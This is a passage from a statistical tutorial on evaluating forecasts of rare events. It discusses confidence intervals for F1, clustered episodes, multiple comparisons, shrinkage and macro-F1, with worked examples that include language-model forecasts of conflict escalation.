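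| Method | Coverage, about 21 relevant occasions | Average width | Coverage, about 84 relevant occasions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 97.3% | 0.47 | 96.4% |
| Delta | 90.3% | 0.45 | 94.1% |
| Wilson direct | 95.2% | 0.40 | 95.0% |
| Wilson indirect | 95.4% | 0.41 | 95.1% |

In the smaller test, the delta method's intervals failed to contain the true F1 about twice as often as they should have because they were centred in the wrong place, even though they were wider on average than the Wilson intervals.

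Lam and colleagues also applied the methods to a model that picks out suggestions from posts on a software forum. The test set had 833 posts, 87 of them suggestions, and the model had 77 hits, 44 false alarms and 10 misses. Its F1 was 0.740, with a Wilson indirect interval of 0.669 to 0.801. Even with 87 positive cases, the interval was 0.13 wide, far larger than many of the gains researchers report. An earlier team got 0.731 with the same type of model on the same test set, and the difference between the two scores means very little.

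Anglin tested bootstrap confidence intervals for F1 at a base rate of 10%. She simulated 36 combinations of precision and recall, each between 0.50 and 0.95, with test sets of 30 to 500 texts. With 30 to 100 texts, or about 3 to 10 positive cases, the ordinary bootstrap's coverage rarely reached 90%. With 100 to 300 texts, it was still often below 95%.

Her remedy is a regularised bootstrap, which adds one imaginary case each of a hit, a false alarm, a miss and a correct negative to the data before resampling. Its coverage was almost always about 95%. For model A, resampling from the resulting 7 hits, 15 false alarms, 5 misses and 977 correct negatives gives an interval of about 0.18 to 0.61.

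The imaginary cases pull F1 towards 0.50, the score they would have on their own. In Anglin's simulations, the true F1 was never below 0.50 and the ordinary bootstrap tended to be too optimistic, so a downward pull was appropriate. But forecasts of rare events often score much lower than 0.50, as the retweet models did before Liu and colleagues added thresholds, and the imaginary cases raise such scores. For example, they raise the F1 of a model with 1 hit, 9 misses and no false alarms from 0.18 to 0.27. Anglin's results therefore don't show that the method works for weak forecasts of very rare events.

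The Bayesian method raises a similar doubt. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations for F1, its coverage stayed close to the intended level, while the bootstrap's was consistently too low. But they drew the four shares from the same even prior that the method uses, so on average the event occurred half the time. For a rare category with few hits, the imaginary cases that the prior adds can noticeably affect the result.

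Confidence intervals for a weak model's score can be unreliable even when the test is large. In *Confidence Intervals for Evaluation of Data Mining*, Yuan and Jiang (2025) used delta-method intervals for F0.5, a relative of F1 that gives precision more weight. Their models had to identify abalones (sea snails) with exactly six rings, and each simulated test had 3,333 cases. The intervals contained the true score in 94.4% of tests for a model with a true score of 0.25, but in only 90.1% for a logistic regression with a true score of 0.07. The logistic regression probably had very few hits, so its score depended on a handful of cases despite the size of the test. Yuan and Jiang's correction, called blurring, adds a small amount to the estimated variance and raised the logistic regression's coverage to 97.3%.

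### Choosing a method

The right method depends on the number of cases used to calculate the score. The cut-offs in this table are rough guides based on these simulations.

| Quantity | Few cases | Many cases |
|---|---|---|
| Recall or precision | Exact or Wilson interval | Any method, from several hundred positive cases or yes answers |
| F1 for one model | Exact or Wilson interval converted from F*, below about 100 relevant occasions | Delta method or bootstrap, if hits and errors are both numerous |
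| Difference in recall | Exact or mid-p McNemar test, below about 20 disagreements | Chi-squared McNemar test |
| Difference in F1 | Paired bootstrap, as a rough guide only | Paired bootstrap |

Standard statistical software includes exact and Wilson intervals, so they take no more effort than the normal formula, and there is little reason to use anything else for recall. With fewer than about five positive cases, every valid interval is so wide that a reader learns almost as much from the counts alone.

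### What the intervals leave out

All these methods assume that the test cases are independent and that future cases will resemble them. Several days of fighting in one outbreak are not independent, so an interval calculated as if they were will be too narrow. If someone picks a category because its score was high, the interval for it will be too optimistic. Yuan and Jiang add that their intervals describe one trained model. The intervals don't cover how much the score could change if the same kind of model were trained again on other data.

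For a claim about robustness, the interval's most serious omission is changed conditions. In the border-clash example, B's interval after the first year was 0.44 to 0.97. The next year clashes spread to new borders, and B's recall was 0.40, below the lower limit. The interval was a valid estimate only of B's recall on more clashes like the first ten. A thousand clashes at the two disputed crossings would have made it much narrower but no better at predicting B's recall elsewhere.

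## Clustered events and the number of independent cases

The intervals for models A and B are calculated as if the ten positive cases were independent. Suppose instead that the cases are ten days of fighting from two outbreaks, and that B's two extra hits are consecutive days of the same outbreak. Whatever helped B predict the first day probably helped it predict the second, so its lead comes from one episode (a single real-world occurrence that can fill many rows of a dataset).

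Clustering also distorts significance tests. In the comparison of models B and D, B caught six events that D missed, and the test gave a p-value of 0.03 by treating each disagreement as an independent coin toss. If all six events were days of one outbreak, they count as a single toss, and the p-value is 1.

### Why rare events cluster

One event can set off others, as an earthquake sets off aftershocks. Mohammadigheymasi, Mousavi and Pombo (2026), in *ANADEF*, estimated that 68% to 71% of earthquakes of magnitude 2.5 or more in the Zagros mountains of Iran were triggered by other earthquakes. Of the 55 earthquakes of magnitude 5 or more in their test period, only 9 were aftershocks of others in that group. Clustering therefore depends on how researchers define the category, and rare categories are not always the most clustered.

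Conflict events also cluster. Browning, Patten and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian spatiotemporal modelling of political violence and conflict events*, fitted models to weekly counts from Bangladesh, Nepal, Pakistan and Sri Lanka. Models in which each event temporarily raises the chance of more events fitted better than models with a fixed rate for each district. There were often many weeks without explosions or other remote violence, but the events that did occur strongly raised the risk of more. Protests and riots more often arose independently.

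Events can also share a cause. *Cyber risk modeling using a two-phase Hawkes process with external excitation* (2023) attributes clusters of cyberattacks both to contagion, where one attack leads to another, and to software vulnerabilities that many attackers exploit at once.

The design of the dataset can add further repetition. If a model predicts every day whether a war will begin within the next ten days, one war produces ten positive rows.

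### From 50 rows to five episodes

The loss of information depends on how similar the rows of an episode are. Let M be the number of rows in each episode, and let ρ be the correlation between a model's results on two rows of the same episode. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022), in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, explain that clustering multiplies the variance of an estimate by

1 + (M − 1)ρ

Dividing the number of rows by this factor gives the effective number of independent cases. The table shows this calculation for a model that predicted 30 of 50 positive cases. The 50 cases came from five episodes of ten rows each.

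| Correlation within episodes | Variance multiplied by | Effective number of cases | Standard error of recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50 | 0.07 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 18 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 9 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 0.22 |

Recording the same episodes more often hardly helps. With a correlation of 0.5 within each episode, five episodes never provide more information than ten independent cases, even if hourly records turn them into thousands of rows. False alarms cluster too, because a model that overestimates the risk in a tense month may raise a false alarm every day, so precision and F1 are also less certain than the number of rows suggests.

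### Forecasting explosive share prices

In *Optimal Stratified Allocation for Rare-Event Onset Forecasting in Dependent Sequences*, Singh (2026) found a gain on a rare event that looked like evidence of robustness, but declined to claim that it was. The event was a statistical test beginning to flag a share price as explosive. The test flags days on which a price has accelerated too much to fit a random walk, in which past movements don't help predict future ones. The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas publishes similar indicators for house prices.

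The data covered 350 US stocks from 2004 to 2011. At the end of each trading day, a model took the stocks that the test was not already flagging and ranked them by the probability that the test would start flagging them within the next 5, 10 or 20 trading days. On average, 0.4%, 0.7% and 1.4% of the rows were positive at the three horizons.

An onset, the first day of a flagged episode, produces up to h positive rows at a horizon of h days. The five test periods together had 779 positive rows at the 5-day horizon, 1,464 at 10 days and 2,799 at 20 days. Dividing each total by its horizon gives 156, 146 and 140, so roughly the same onsets probably account for all three totals, even though the number of positive rows more than tripled from the 5-day to the 20-day horizon.

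Singh trained one model on all the rows and others on class-balanced samples of 1% to 20% of them. Each sample had as many positive as negative rows, or all the positive rows if there were too few. All the models gave positive cases the same extra weight, so none treated the event as more common than the others did. The score was average precision, so a lower threshold cannot explain the gain either.

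At the 10-day horizon, the fully trained model had an average precision of 0.0217, about three times the base rate. Training on class-balanced samples raised average precision by 0.0052 to 0.0086, depending on sample size, and took less than half the time. The table gives the results by period for the 2.5% sample.

| Test period | Positive rows | ROC area, full training | Average precision, full training | Gain from the 2.5% sample |
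|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–Dec 2009 | 28 | 0.483 | 0.0014 | +0.0011 |
| Jan–July 2010 | 228 | 0.830 | 0.0245 | +0.0028 |
| July–Dec 2010 | 156 | 0.137 | 0.0019 | +0.0229 |
| Jan–July 2011 | 225 | 0.868 | 0.0285 | +0.0096 |
| July–Dec 2011 | 827 | 0.776 | 0.0521 | +0.0047 |
| Average | | 0.619 | 0.0217 | +0.0082 |

In the second half of 2010, the fully trained model usually ranked events below non-events. Its ROC area was 0.137, where guessing would give 0.5. The model trained on the 2.5% sample had an average precision of 0.0249, close to its score in the previous period. Singh attributes roughly half of the average gain to the second half of 2010. Calculated from the period-by-period differences, the share is 54% to 67%, depending on the sample size. Without this period, the average gain from the 2.5% sample falls from 0.0082 to 0.0045.

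The inputs' typical values gave little warning of the failure. They were closer to their training values than in the second half of 2009, when the ranking was poor but not inverted. However, three measures of volatility and one of skewness correlated with onsets in the opposite direction from the other periods. This reversal does not fully explain the failure, because the same inputs also reversed at the 5-day horizon, where the fully trained model ranked stocks well in that period.

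### Why five periods are too few

A sign test is the same calculation as McNemar's test, with periods in place of events. If the two training methods were equally good, the probability that all five periods would favour the same one is 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625. This is the lowest p-value the test can give with five periods, however large the gains, so the result cannot be significant at the conventional 0.05 level.

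The 2.5% sample was also the only one of the five sizes that beat full training in every period. Singh tested 54 combinations of sampling method, sample size and horizon. If none of them made any difference, we would still expect one or two to beat full training in all five periods by chance.

Singh also calculated a 95% interval for the gain, from 0.0022 to 0.0160, by resampling the periods and the repeated training runs within them. The interval excludes zero mostly because all five periods showed a gain, so resamples of those periods tend to show one too. Because this adds little evidence beyond the agreement of the five signs, Singh relies on the sign test.

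The gain from class-balanced training may still be real protection against one kind of change. At the 5-day horizon, where the fully trained model did not fail, class-balanced samples changed average precision by −0.0013 to +0.0011. Singh's theory predicted the largest gain there because the event was rarest, so the gain tracked the failure of full training more closely than the rarity of the event. Singh suggests that a higher share of positive rows makes a model less able to rely on patterns in negative rows that may later reverse. Someone who expects such reversals has a good reason to try class-balanced training.

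For a claim about protection against reversals, each reversal counts as one case, and there was only one, despite the 156 positive rows in that half-year. The ranking was also inverted at the 20-day horizon, but in the same period, so that is not a second case. Singh writes that general robustness to this kind of shift "cannot be settled by one occurrence" and proposes testing it on a longer series.

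### Counting and scoring episodes

The first remedy is to report the number of episodes next to the number of rows. This requires a rule for where one episode ends and the next begins. Singh merged flagged stretches separated by no more than two unflagged days, then dropped any that lasted less than five days. For fighting, a new episode might begin after 30 days without a death. Testers should choose the rule before they see the scores and check whether another reasonable rule changes the result.

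Testers can then calculate recall by episode, counting an episode as caught if the model raised an alarm in the days before it began. This makes hits easier to get. A model that raises an alarm on a random 10% of days would catch 65% of episodes if it had ten days to catch each one. Testers therefore also need to report false alarms, and to group repeated alarms in the same way.

Singh treated alarms for the same stock within five days as one. At the 10-day horizon, the model trained on the 2.5% sample caught 24% of episodes with 1.03 false alarms per stock per year, and the fully trained model caught 15% with 1.16. The difference in false alarms favoured the fully trained model, since a setting that allows more of them also tends to catch more episodes. At a looser setting, the first model caught 43% with 1.64 false alarms and the second caught 41% with 1.84. These results favour class-balanced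 training, but Singh did not document why the 2.5% sample was chosen for this comparison.

### Resampling episodes and clustering standard errors

A confidence interval for recall should treat each episode as one unit. Suppose the 50 positive cases come from five episodes of ten rows each, and the model had 10, 10, 8, 2 and 0 hits in them. Its recall is 30/50, or 0.60. The ordinary bootstrap resamples single rows, which breaks up the episodes. A cluster bootstrap draws five whole episodes with replacement each time and recalculates recall from all their rows.

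Clustered standard errors do the same thing with a formula. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends them for tests of language models. The formula subtracts the overall recall from each row's result (1 for a hit, 0 for a miss) and adds up the differences within each episode. In the example, the totals are 4, 4, 2, −4 and −6. Their squares sum to 88, so the standard error is √88/50 = 0.19, compared with 0.07 from the ordinary formula.

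| Method | 95% interval for a recall of 0.60 |
|---|---|
| Resampling rows | 0.46 to 0.74 |
| Resampling episodes | 0.24 to 0.96 |
| Clustered standard error | 0.23 to 0.97 |
| Clustered standard error, adjusted for five episodes | 0.02 to 1.18 |

To compare two models, testers apply the same formula to the difference between the models' results on each row. Miller found that on a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. The software library *evalci* (2026) calculates clustered standard errors automatically.

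The last row of the table uses a standard correction for small numbers of clusters. Its upper limit is impossible, which shows how little five episodes can establish. MacKinnon and colleagues warn that clustered errors can be unreliable in finite samples and usually recommend a specialised bootstrap as well. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites a conventional minimum of about 50 clusters. With 11 to 20 clusters, tests meant to have a 5% false positive rate have a rate of 8% to 12%.

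Bowyer and colleagues also found that clustered standard errors made intervals too narrow in small tests. Of the methods they compared, only a Bayesian model that gives each cluster its own success rate had the right coverage at every sample size. That model would suit a category with few episodes, though its result would depend heavily on the prior.

F1 and average precision also depend on rows without events, so testers need to resample blocks of time that include quiet days. Singh drew blocks of 20 trading days and kept all the stocks together on each date, because stock prices tend to move together. Blocks should be longer than a typical episode, or the resampling will split episodes.

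### Leaving a gap between training and test data

Clustering can inflate the score, as well as confidence in it, if parts of one episode appear in both the training and test data. In *How to Train Your Flare Prediction Model*, Ahmadzadeh, Aydın and colleagues (2021) measured this for solar flares. Each row of their data described 12 hours of activity in one region of the sun, and a new row began every hour, so neighbouring rows shared 11 of their 12 hours.

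The model's average Youden's J was 0.92 when the rows of one period were split at random into training and test sets, but 0.60 when it was trained on one period and tested on another. The random split raised the score because the test set contained near-copies of training rows. Some of the difference may also reflect real changes in the sun between periods, but a forecaster has to cope with those too.

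A gap in time between the two sets prevents this overlap. Singh calculated the minimum length by adding three quantities:

- 60 trading days, the longest stretch of past data used in any input
- 20 days, the longest forecast horizon
- 7 days, the time needed to confirm that a flagged stretch counts as an episode

The total is 87 days, and Singh used 140. *ORCA* (2026), which forecasts rare movements of the S&P 500 share index, leaves only ten days between training and testing, the same as its forecast horizon. This ensures that the training outcomes were known before testing began, but inputs calculated from earlier prices can still overlap with those outcomes.

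For wars and other long episodes, even a gap of several months between the training and test data may be too short. Testers can then assign each episode entirely to one set, as some flare researchers do with regions of the sun.

### Showing results by period

A gap does not help if one event decides most of the outcomes within the test period. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of forecasts made in September 2024 about American politics and economics in 2025. Many of the answers depended on who won the presidential election. A model that treated one candidate's victory as certain would have had a good chance of beating a model whose probabilities reflected the real uncertainty, because a correct guess would have improved many answers at once. When testers compare many models, the one with the best score is likely to have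 made a lucky bet of this kind.

Paleka and colleagues recommend several separate test periods, each with its own forecast date, so that such an event affects only one of them. A single period can also make a model look unusually bad. Browning and colleagues tested their conflict models on the first three months of 2015, when a political crisis in Bangladesh caused a surge of events. The preceding year had been quiet, and the models' forecasts for riots, protests and explosions there were far too low. Their performance in that test is weak evidence of how they would do in an ordinary quarter or a different crisis.

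Pooling the periods into one score can hide such differences. When Singh lengthened the gap to 180 days and pooled all five periods on a common scale, the 2.5% sample's gain over full training almost disappeared, with average precision at the 10-day horizon of 0.0304 for the sample and 0.0302 for full training. This is probably partly because the second half of 2011 supplied more than half of the positive rows, so the period in which full training failed had much less influence than in an average that counts each period equally.

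A table of results by period shows whether a gain is widespread or comes from one unusual stretch, and how much more data a firm conclusion would need. A sign test gives a p-value below 0.05 if six out of six periods agree, or eight out of nine. With half-year periods like Singh's, six periods take three years of test data and nine take four and a half.

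## Picking and averaging across many categories

The argument's fourth premise is that the category where B leads is typical of rare categories. Most tests cover many categories, but readers usually see only the results for a few, often those with the largest gains, or an average across all of them. Both can mislead when some categories have few positive cases.

### The largest gain among eight categories

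Suppose models A and B both have a true recall of 0.60 in every category, and each category has ten positive cases. If the models make their errors independently, B's measured recall will be at least 0.20 higher than A's in about one category in four. With eight categories, the probability that B leads by that much in at least one is 1 − 0.75⁸, or about 90%.

Similar models tend to catch the same events, so one is less likely to lead the other by chance. The last column of the table assumes that both models catch 50% of events, both miss 30%, and each catches 10% that the other misses.

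| Number of categories | Chance of a 20-point lead for B, independent hits | Chance of a 20-point lead for B, shared hits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 14% |
| 4 | 68% | 44% |
| 8 | 90% | 69% |
| 20 | 99.7% | 95% |

If hits are independent, B's largest lead across the eight categories averages 31 points, even though B is no better than A. So a reader who sees a 20-point lead on border clashes needs to know how many other categories the testers scored.

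Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024), in *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, used real forecasts to measure how much better a method can look when the datasets are chosen to favor it. They ranked 13 methods for predicting quantities such as tourist numbers and road traffic on more than a dozen datasets, then looked for the subset on which each method ranked best. With four well-chosen datasets, 46% of the methods could be presented as the best and 77% as one of the top three. The study did not measure how often researchers choose datasets this way. Chance explains only part of the result, because some methods do suit some datasets better. TCN and Informer each ranked anywhere from first to thirteenth depending on the dataset, so a win on one dataset was weak evidence that they would do well on another.

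Selecting which results to report can make even a useless idea look good. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018) describes a method for classifying sequences of measurements that simply deletes the first quarter of every sequence. It beats the standard baseline on all 20 datasets that its inventors chose to show, but not on the archive as a whole.

### Correcting for the number of comparisons

If two models are equally good, a significance test with a 5% false-positive rate will find a difference in at least one of eight independent categories 34% of the time. The Bonferroni correction reduces this risk by dividing the cut-off by the number of tests, here 0.05/8, or about 0.006. Under McNemar's test, B would then need to catch nine events that A missed, instead of six, while also catching every event that A caught. A category with ten events will hardly ever include nine such events.

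This loss of power is the usual objection to the correction. Verhoeven, Simonsen and McIntyre (2005), in *Implementing false discovery rate control*, recommend an alternative that limits the share of false positives among the significant results, rather than the chance of getting any. It suits a search through many categories for ones to examine further, where a few false leads do little harm, but a claim that rests on a single category needs the stricter correction.

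A correction for multiple tests has to count every category the testers looked at, even if they publish only one. Researchers often skip this correction. Wilks (2016), in *The Stippling Shows Statistically Significant Gridpoints*, says the dominant practice in weather and climate research is to test each point on a map separately and report every "significant" one without adjustment.

Pooling rare categories is often better for supporting a claim about them in general. If the models were equally good and their hits independent, B would lead by 20 points in fewer than 1% of tests that pooled eight categories with ten events each, or 80 events. A pooled lead cannot show which categories improved, but it doesn't depend on choosing one of them.

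### Regression to the mean

An unusually large gain in one category is probably partly luck, and that part will not carry over to new events. If A and B are equally good, B's lead in its best category, which averages 31 points, will average zero in a second test of that category. If B is truly 5 points better in every category, the second test will show a lead of about 5 points. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on choosing between treatments in experiments, uses the term "winner's curse" for the gap between the winner's measured result and its true one.

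In a well-known example from baseball, Bradley Efron and Carl Morris compared the batting averages of 18 major-league players over their first 45 attempts in 1970 with their averages over the rest of the season. *Baseball Batting Average Shrinkage Estimates* (huynhnguyen, 2016) reproduces the data. The six players with the highest early averages all declined, from a mean of 0.348 to 0.281. The top player fell from 0.400 to 0.346 and the second from 0.378 to 0.298. Their averages fell because the early figures had overstated how good they were, not because they had become worse players.

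The simplest remedy is to use one set of events to pick the category and another to measure the gain. When there are too few events to split, testers can estimate how much of the gain would remain on new events.

### Shrinking category scores towards the average

Shrinkage moves each category's score towards the model's overall score, and moves it further when the category has few cases. *DIAG* (2026), a paper on training models to do mathematics, uses a simple version for topics with few examples. Applied to recall, the formula is

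(hits + k × overall recall) / (positive cases + k)

This is the same as adding k imaginary events on which the model performed at its average level. The right value of k depends on how much true recall varies between categories. If true recall has a standard deviation of 0.10 around an average of 0.60, k should be about 0.60 × 0.40 / 0.10² = 24. B's recall of 8 out of 10 then becomes (8 + 14.4)/34 = 0.66, while 80 out of 100 would become 0.76. If A's overall recall is also 0.60, its 6 out of 10 stays at 0.60, so B's lead in the small category falls from 20 points to 6.

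Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024), in *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, tested a more elaborate version on language models. They shrank each topic's score toward a prediction for that topic, based on features such as the model's confidence, rather than toward the overall score. They drew small samples from question sets, estimated accuracy on each topic and compared the estimates with accuracy on the full data. On average, shrinkage reduced the squared error by about 30% compared with the raw topic scores. It helped little or not at all where topics had many questions.

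Statisticians do the same with groups of patients in drug trials. According to *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026), evidence from pairs of identical trials suggests that shrunken results can predict better than raw ones. In *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling*, Corani, Benavoli and colleagues (2016) apply the idea to differences between two models. They analyse all the datasets together to reduce the error in each estimate.

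Shrinkage also lowers the model's score in a category where it really is exceptional. Shrinkage works best when categories resemble each other, as school subjects seem to. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) examined the results of 4,272 language models on 56 subjects and found that scores in different subjects were highly correlated. Event categories may have less in common, so testers should publish the raw counts next to the shrunken scores.

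### How much forecasting skill varies by category

On average, measured scores vary more between categories than true scores do. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) shows that the variance of the measured scores equals, on average, the variance of the true scores plus the average sampling variance. For example, if a model's true recall is 0.60 in all eight categories and each has ten events, its best and worst measured recalls will differ by more than 40 percentage points on average.

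This matters for *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (Karkar and Chopra, 2026), which concludes that the forecasting ability of language models depends heavily on the subject. The paper tested four models, all from 2025 or earlier, on 150 yes/no questions from prediction markets. Each of the six categories had 25 questions, so one question changes a model's accuracy in a category by 4 percentage points. The table shows the models' accuracy without access to news.

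| Category | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geopolitics | 84% | 84% | 88% | 84% |
| Politics | 68% | 64% | 72% | 64% |
| Technology | 68% | 64% | 72% | 68% |
| Entertainment | 68% | 68% | 64% | 52% |
| Sports | 48% | 48% | 60% | 52% |
| Finance | 44% | 48% | 40% | 56% |

Karkar and Chopra give no confidence intervals. The Wilson interval for 21 right answers out of 25 is 65% to 94%, and for 12 out of 25 it is 30% to 67%. Claude's six scores have a standard deviation of 15 points. Subtracting the sampling variance leaves a standard deviation of 11 to 12 points, and the same calculation for GPT-5 leaves about 8. So accuracy probably varies by category, but less than the scores in the table do.

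Even a real difference in accuracy between categories may not reflect a difference in skill. All four models did best on geopolitics, but if 21 of those 25 questions resolved as "no", a forecaster that always said "no" would also have scored 84%. Without a baseline for each category, we can't tell from accuracy whether the models were more skilled at geopolitics. The published Brier scores don't help much either. GPT-4.1 has a Brier score of 0.40 on geopolitics, but with 22 of 25 answers right, it could not have scored above 0.34 if its probabilities agreed with its answers. The calculation may have treated some of its confidence in "no" as the probability of "yes".

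Karkar and Chopra also report that news articles helped in finance and sports but hurt in entertainment and technology. Across the 24 combinations of model and category, the two largest changes were a gain of seven questions and a loss of seven. Even if no answers changed in the other direction, each change would have a p-value of 0.016, well above the Bonferroni cut-off of 0.002 for 24 tests.

A larger study has the same difficulty in its small categories. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, scored six models on resolved market questions, including about 1,500 that closed after the end of June 2025. They found no significant overall difference between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and its successor, 4.6. On entertainment, 4.6 appeared much better, with a Brier score of 0.036 against 0.150 for 4.5, but those scores come from only 10 and 14 questions respectively. The paper marks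 categories with fewer than 20 questions as "directional only".

Above that cut-off, results still varied between models. On 34 geopolitics questions, Claude Opus 4.1 had a Brier score of 0.102 and the newer Opus 4.6 had 0.229. Among categories with at least 20 questions, geopolitics was the older model's best and the newer model's worst. About five confidently wrong forecasts would account for that gap. The geopolitics scores would be a poor guide to how the two models compare elsewhere, since their overall scores were close, at 0.183 and 0.192.

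### The weight of a tiny category in macro-F1

Averaging over all categories avoids having to choose one, but the result depends on the weights. Macro-F1 gives a category with three positive cases the same weight as one with 700. Suppose a model catches one of the three and raises no false alarms. Its F1 for that category is 0.50. One more hit would raise it to 0.80, which would add 0.03 to macro-F1 in a test with ten categories. The category with 700 cases would need about 233 more hits to add as much, starting from the same precision and recall.

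*Why only Micro-F1?* (Harbecke, Chen and colleagues, 2022) compares two models that label the relation between two things named in a sentence, using a standard dataset called SemEval. BERT-EM led on micro-F1 by 89.1 to 88.4, while PTR led on macro-F1 by 87.8 to 82.7. But one of the 18 relations in the macro-F1 average had a single test case, which could change the average by up to 5.6 points. PTR's lead was 5.1 points, so that one case may have decided which model came out ahead on macro-F1.

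The difference in macro-F1 was highly significant over five training runs of each model. That test shows that retraining the models would probably give the same result on the same sentences, but not that PTR would do better on a second example of the rare relation.

### Three correct forecasts in Sudan

In *Do Large Language Models Know Conflict?*, Nemkova, Lingareddy and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4 to predict whether the next month in a country would bring escalation, de-escalation, stable conflict or peace. In one setting the model relied only on what it had learned in training, and in the other it also received news summaries and recent death counts. GPT-4 is several generations old, so the results are useful for understanding the score, not for judging current models.

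For Sudan, the additional information raised macro-F1 from 0.214 to 0.333 but lowered accuracy from 0.746 to 0.729. The counts in the table are reconstructed and reproduce all the published classification scores for the 59 months.

| | Without news | With news |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions of the commonest category (44 months) | 59, of which 44 correct | 52, of which 40 correct |
| Predictions of one rare category (5 months) | 0 | 7, of which 3 correct |
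| Predictions of the other two categories (10 months) | 0 | 0 |
| F1, commonest category | 0.854 | 0.833 |
| F1, rare category | 0 | 0.500 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.214 | 0.333 |
| Accuracy | 0.746 | 0.729 |

Without news, the model's scores are the same as those of a forecaster that predicts the most common category every month. Such a forecaster has an F1 of 0.854 for that category and 0 for the other three, so its macro-F1 is 0.854/4 = 0.214. With news, the model made four fewer correct forecasts in the most common category and three more in a rare one. This lowered accuracy by one month in 59 but raised macro-F1 by more than half.

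The three hits are some evidence of skill, because seven months chosen at random would include three or more of the five rare ones only about 1% of the time. But the exact interval for a recall of 3/5 runs from 0.15 to 0.95, and if the five months were consecutive, they may all belong to one episode. The model also found none of the ten months in the other two categories, so the higher average does not mean it got better at rare categories in general.

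Nemkova and colleagues conclude that retrieved information helps especially with "minority classes such as escalation and de-escalation", but their tables support this only weakly. They also write that macro-F1 for Ethiopia rose from 0.209 to 0.271, but in their table it is 0.209 in both settings, and 0.271 is for Israel.

The Somalia results show that macro-F1 can also fall for a bad reason. In a second version of the task, Nemkova and colleagues derived the category from GPT-4's predicted number of deaths. Adding news left accuracy at 0.831 but lowered macro-F1 from 0.303 to 0.233. The scores fit a model that, without news, predicted the most common category in all 59 months and was right in 49. With news, it would have predicted that category in 56 months and again been right in 49, which would raise its F1 for that category from 0.907 to 0.933. But at least one of its other three predictions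 would have been a category that never occurred in Somalia, adding a fourth category, with an F1 of zero, to the average.

### What equal weights do not guarantee

Researchers often justify macro-F1 by saying that it treats all categories equally. In *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, Opitz (2024) distinguishes two meanings of this claim. It can mean that each category's score gets the same weight, or that the scores don't depend on how common the categories are. Macro-F1 meets only the first condition, because F1 depends on the base rate. If the base rate in the running example rose from 1% to 10%, with recall and the false-alarm rate unchanged, model A's macro-F1 would rise from 0.70 to 0.83.

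Macro recall, the plain average of the recall for each category, meets the stricter standard. It stays at 0.79 for model A at both base rates, and it equals the accuracy the model would have if all categories were equally common. With n categories, a forecaster that always names the same one has a macro recall of exactly 1/n. GPT-4's macro recall for Sudan without news was 0.25, no better than a constant answer would get. For macro-F1, 1/n is only the highest expected score from uninformed guessing in a large test, so the 0.214 is harder to interpret.

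Opitz suggests that macro recall can indicate how robust a model is to changes in the frequency of categories. This is true if recall within each category stays the same. Opitz notes that his analysis does not cover more complex changes, such as a shift to a new domain. The border clashes that spread to new regions were a change of that kind. With two categories, macro recall is the same as balanced accuracy, so it also heavily penalizes missing a very rare event.

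The name "macro-F1" is ambiguous. Some researchers average the F1 scores of the categories, while others average precision and recall over the categories and then take the harmonic mean, which can give a result up to 0.5 higher. Opitz surveyed 42 papers on language processing competitions and found that fewer than a quarter gave a formula for their metric and almost three-quarters offered no real argument for choosing it. In one competition on the sentiment of tweets, the system ranked fifth by macro recall had the highest accuracy of the top eight, and its recall was much more even across the three categories than that of either joint winner.

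### The case for macro-F1

Micro-F1 has the opposite fault, since a model can fail on every rare category with little effect on its score. On TACRED, another dataset of relations, Harbecke and colleagues found that PTR led a model called RECENT by only 72.5 to 71.5 on micro-F1, but by 60.3 to 43.1 on macro-F1. Anyone who saw only the micro scores would have missed a large difference on the less common relations. Macro-F1, which weights all categories equally, better suits a user who cares about coups as much as about routine diplomatic statements.

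Harbecke and colleagues recommend reporting several averages, including one between the extremes that weights each category by its number of cases to the power of 3/4. A category with 700 cases would count about 60 times as much as one with three, compared with 233 times in weighted F1. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), a study of forecasts on prediction-market questions, similarly repeats its analysis with more even category weights to see whether the results hold.

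When the averages disagree, only the scores for individual categories can show why. *Model validation in machine learning* gives an example with three categories in which micro-F1 is 80% and macro-F1 is 76%. The lower macro-F1 suggests that the model does worse on a less common category, and the results for each category show that it missed half of the 20 cases in the smallest one.

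## A worked case: forecasts of conflict escalation in 22 countries

Most of the problems with category scores appear in one recent dataset. Nemkova (2026), in *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, asked two language models whether armed conflict would escalate in each of 22 countries, month by month, and published each model's precision and recall for every country. Those figures are enough to calculate the number of hits and false alarms. The categories are countries, but the arithmetic would be the same for types of event such as coups or curfews.

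### The data and the forecasters

The outcomes come from ACLED (Armed Conflict Location and Event Data), a database of political violence and protests. A month counts as an escalation if deaths exceed 130% of the country's recent level. The data run from January 2020 to February 2026, and the test uses the last 30 months for each country. The test set has 660 country-months and 132 escalations, a base rate of 20%. Escalation is not rare overall, but no country had more than 12 cases. Myanmar and Ukraine had three each, and Mexico, Belarus and Poland had none.

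Nemkova grouped the countries by the number of English-language news articles per conflict event, which ranged from 0.29 for Myanmar to 63.9 for Israel. The seven least-covered countries had 53 escalations, the eleven in the middle had 74, and the four most-covered (Belarus, Iran, Israel and Poland) had five.

The two models were Meta's Llama-3.3-70B and OpenAI's GPT-4o. In the main test they received only the country's name and the forecast period. In a second test they also received the number of conflict events in each of three earlier months. Nemkova compared them with three simpler forecasters:

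- Always-yes predicts an escalation every month.
- Persistence predicts one if deaths in the last 14 days were more than 1.3 times those in the 14 days before.
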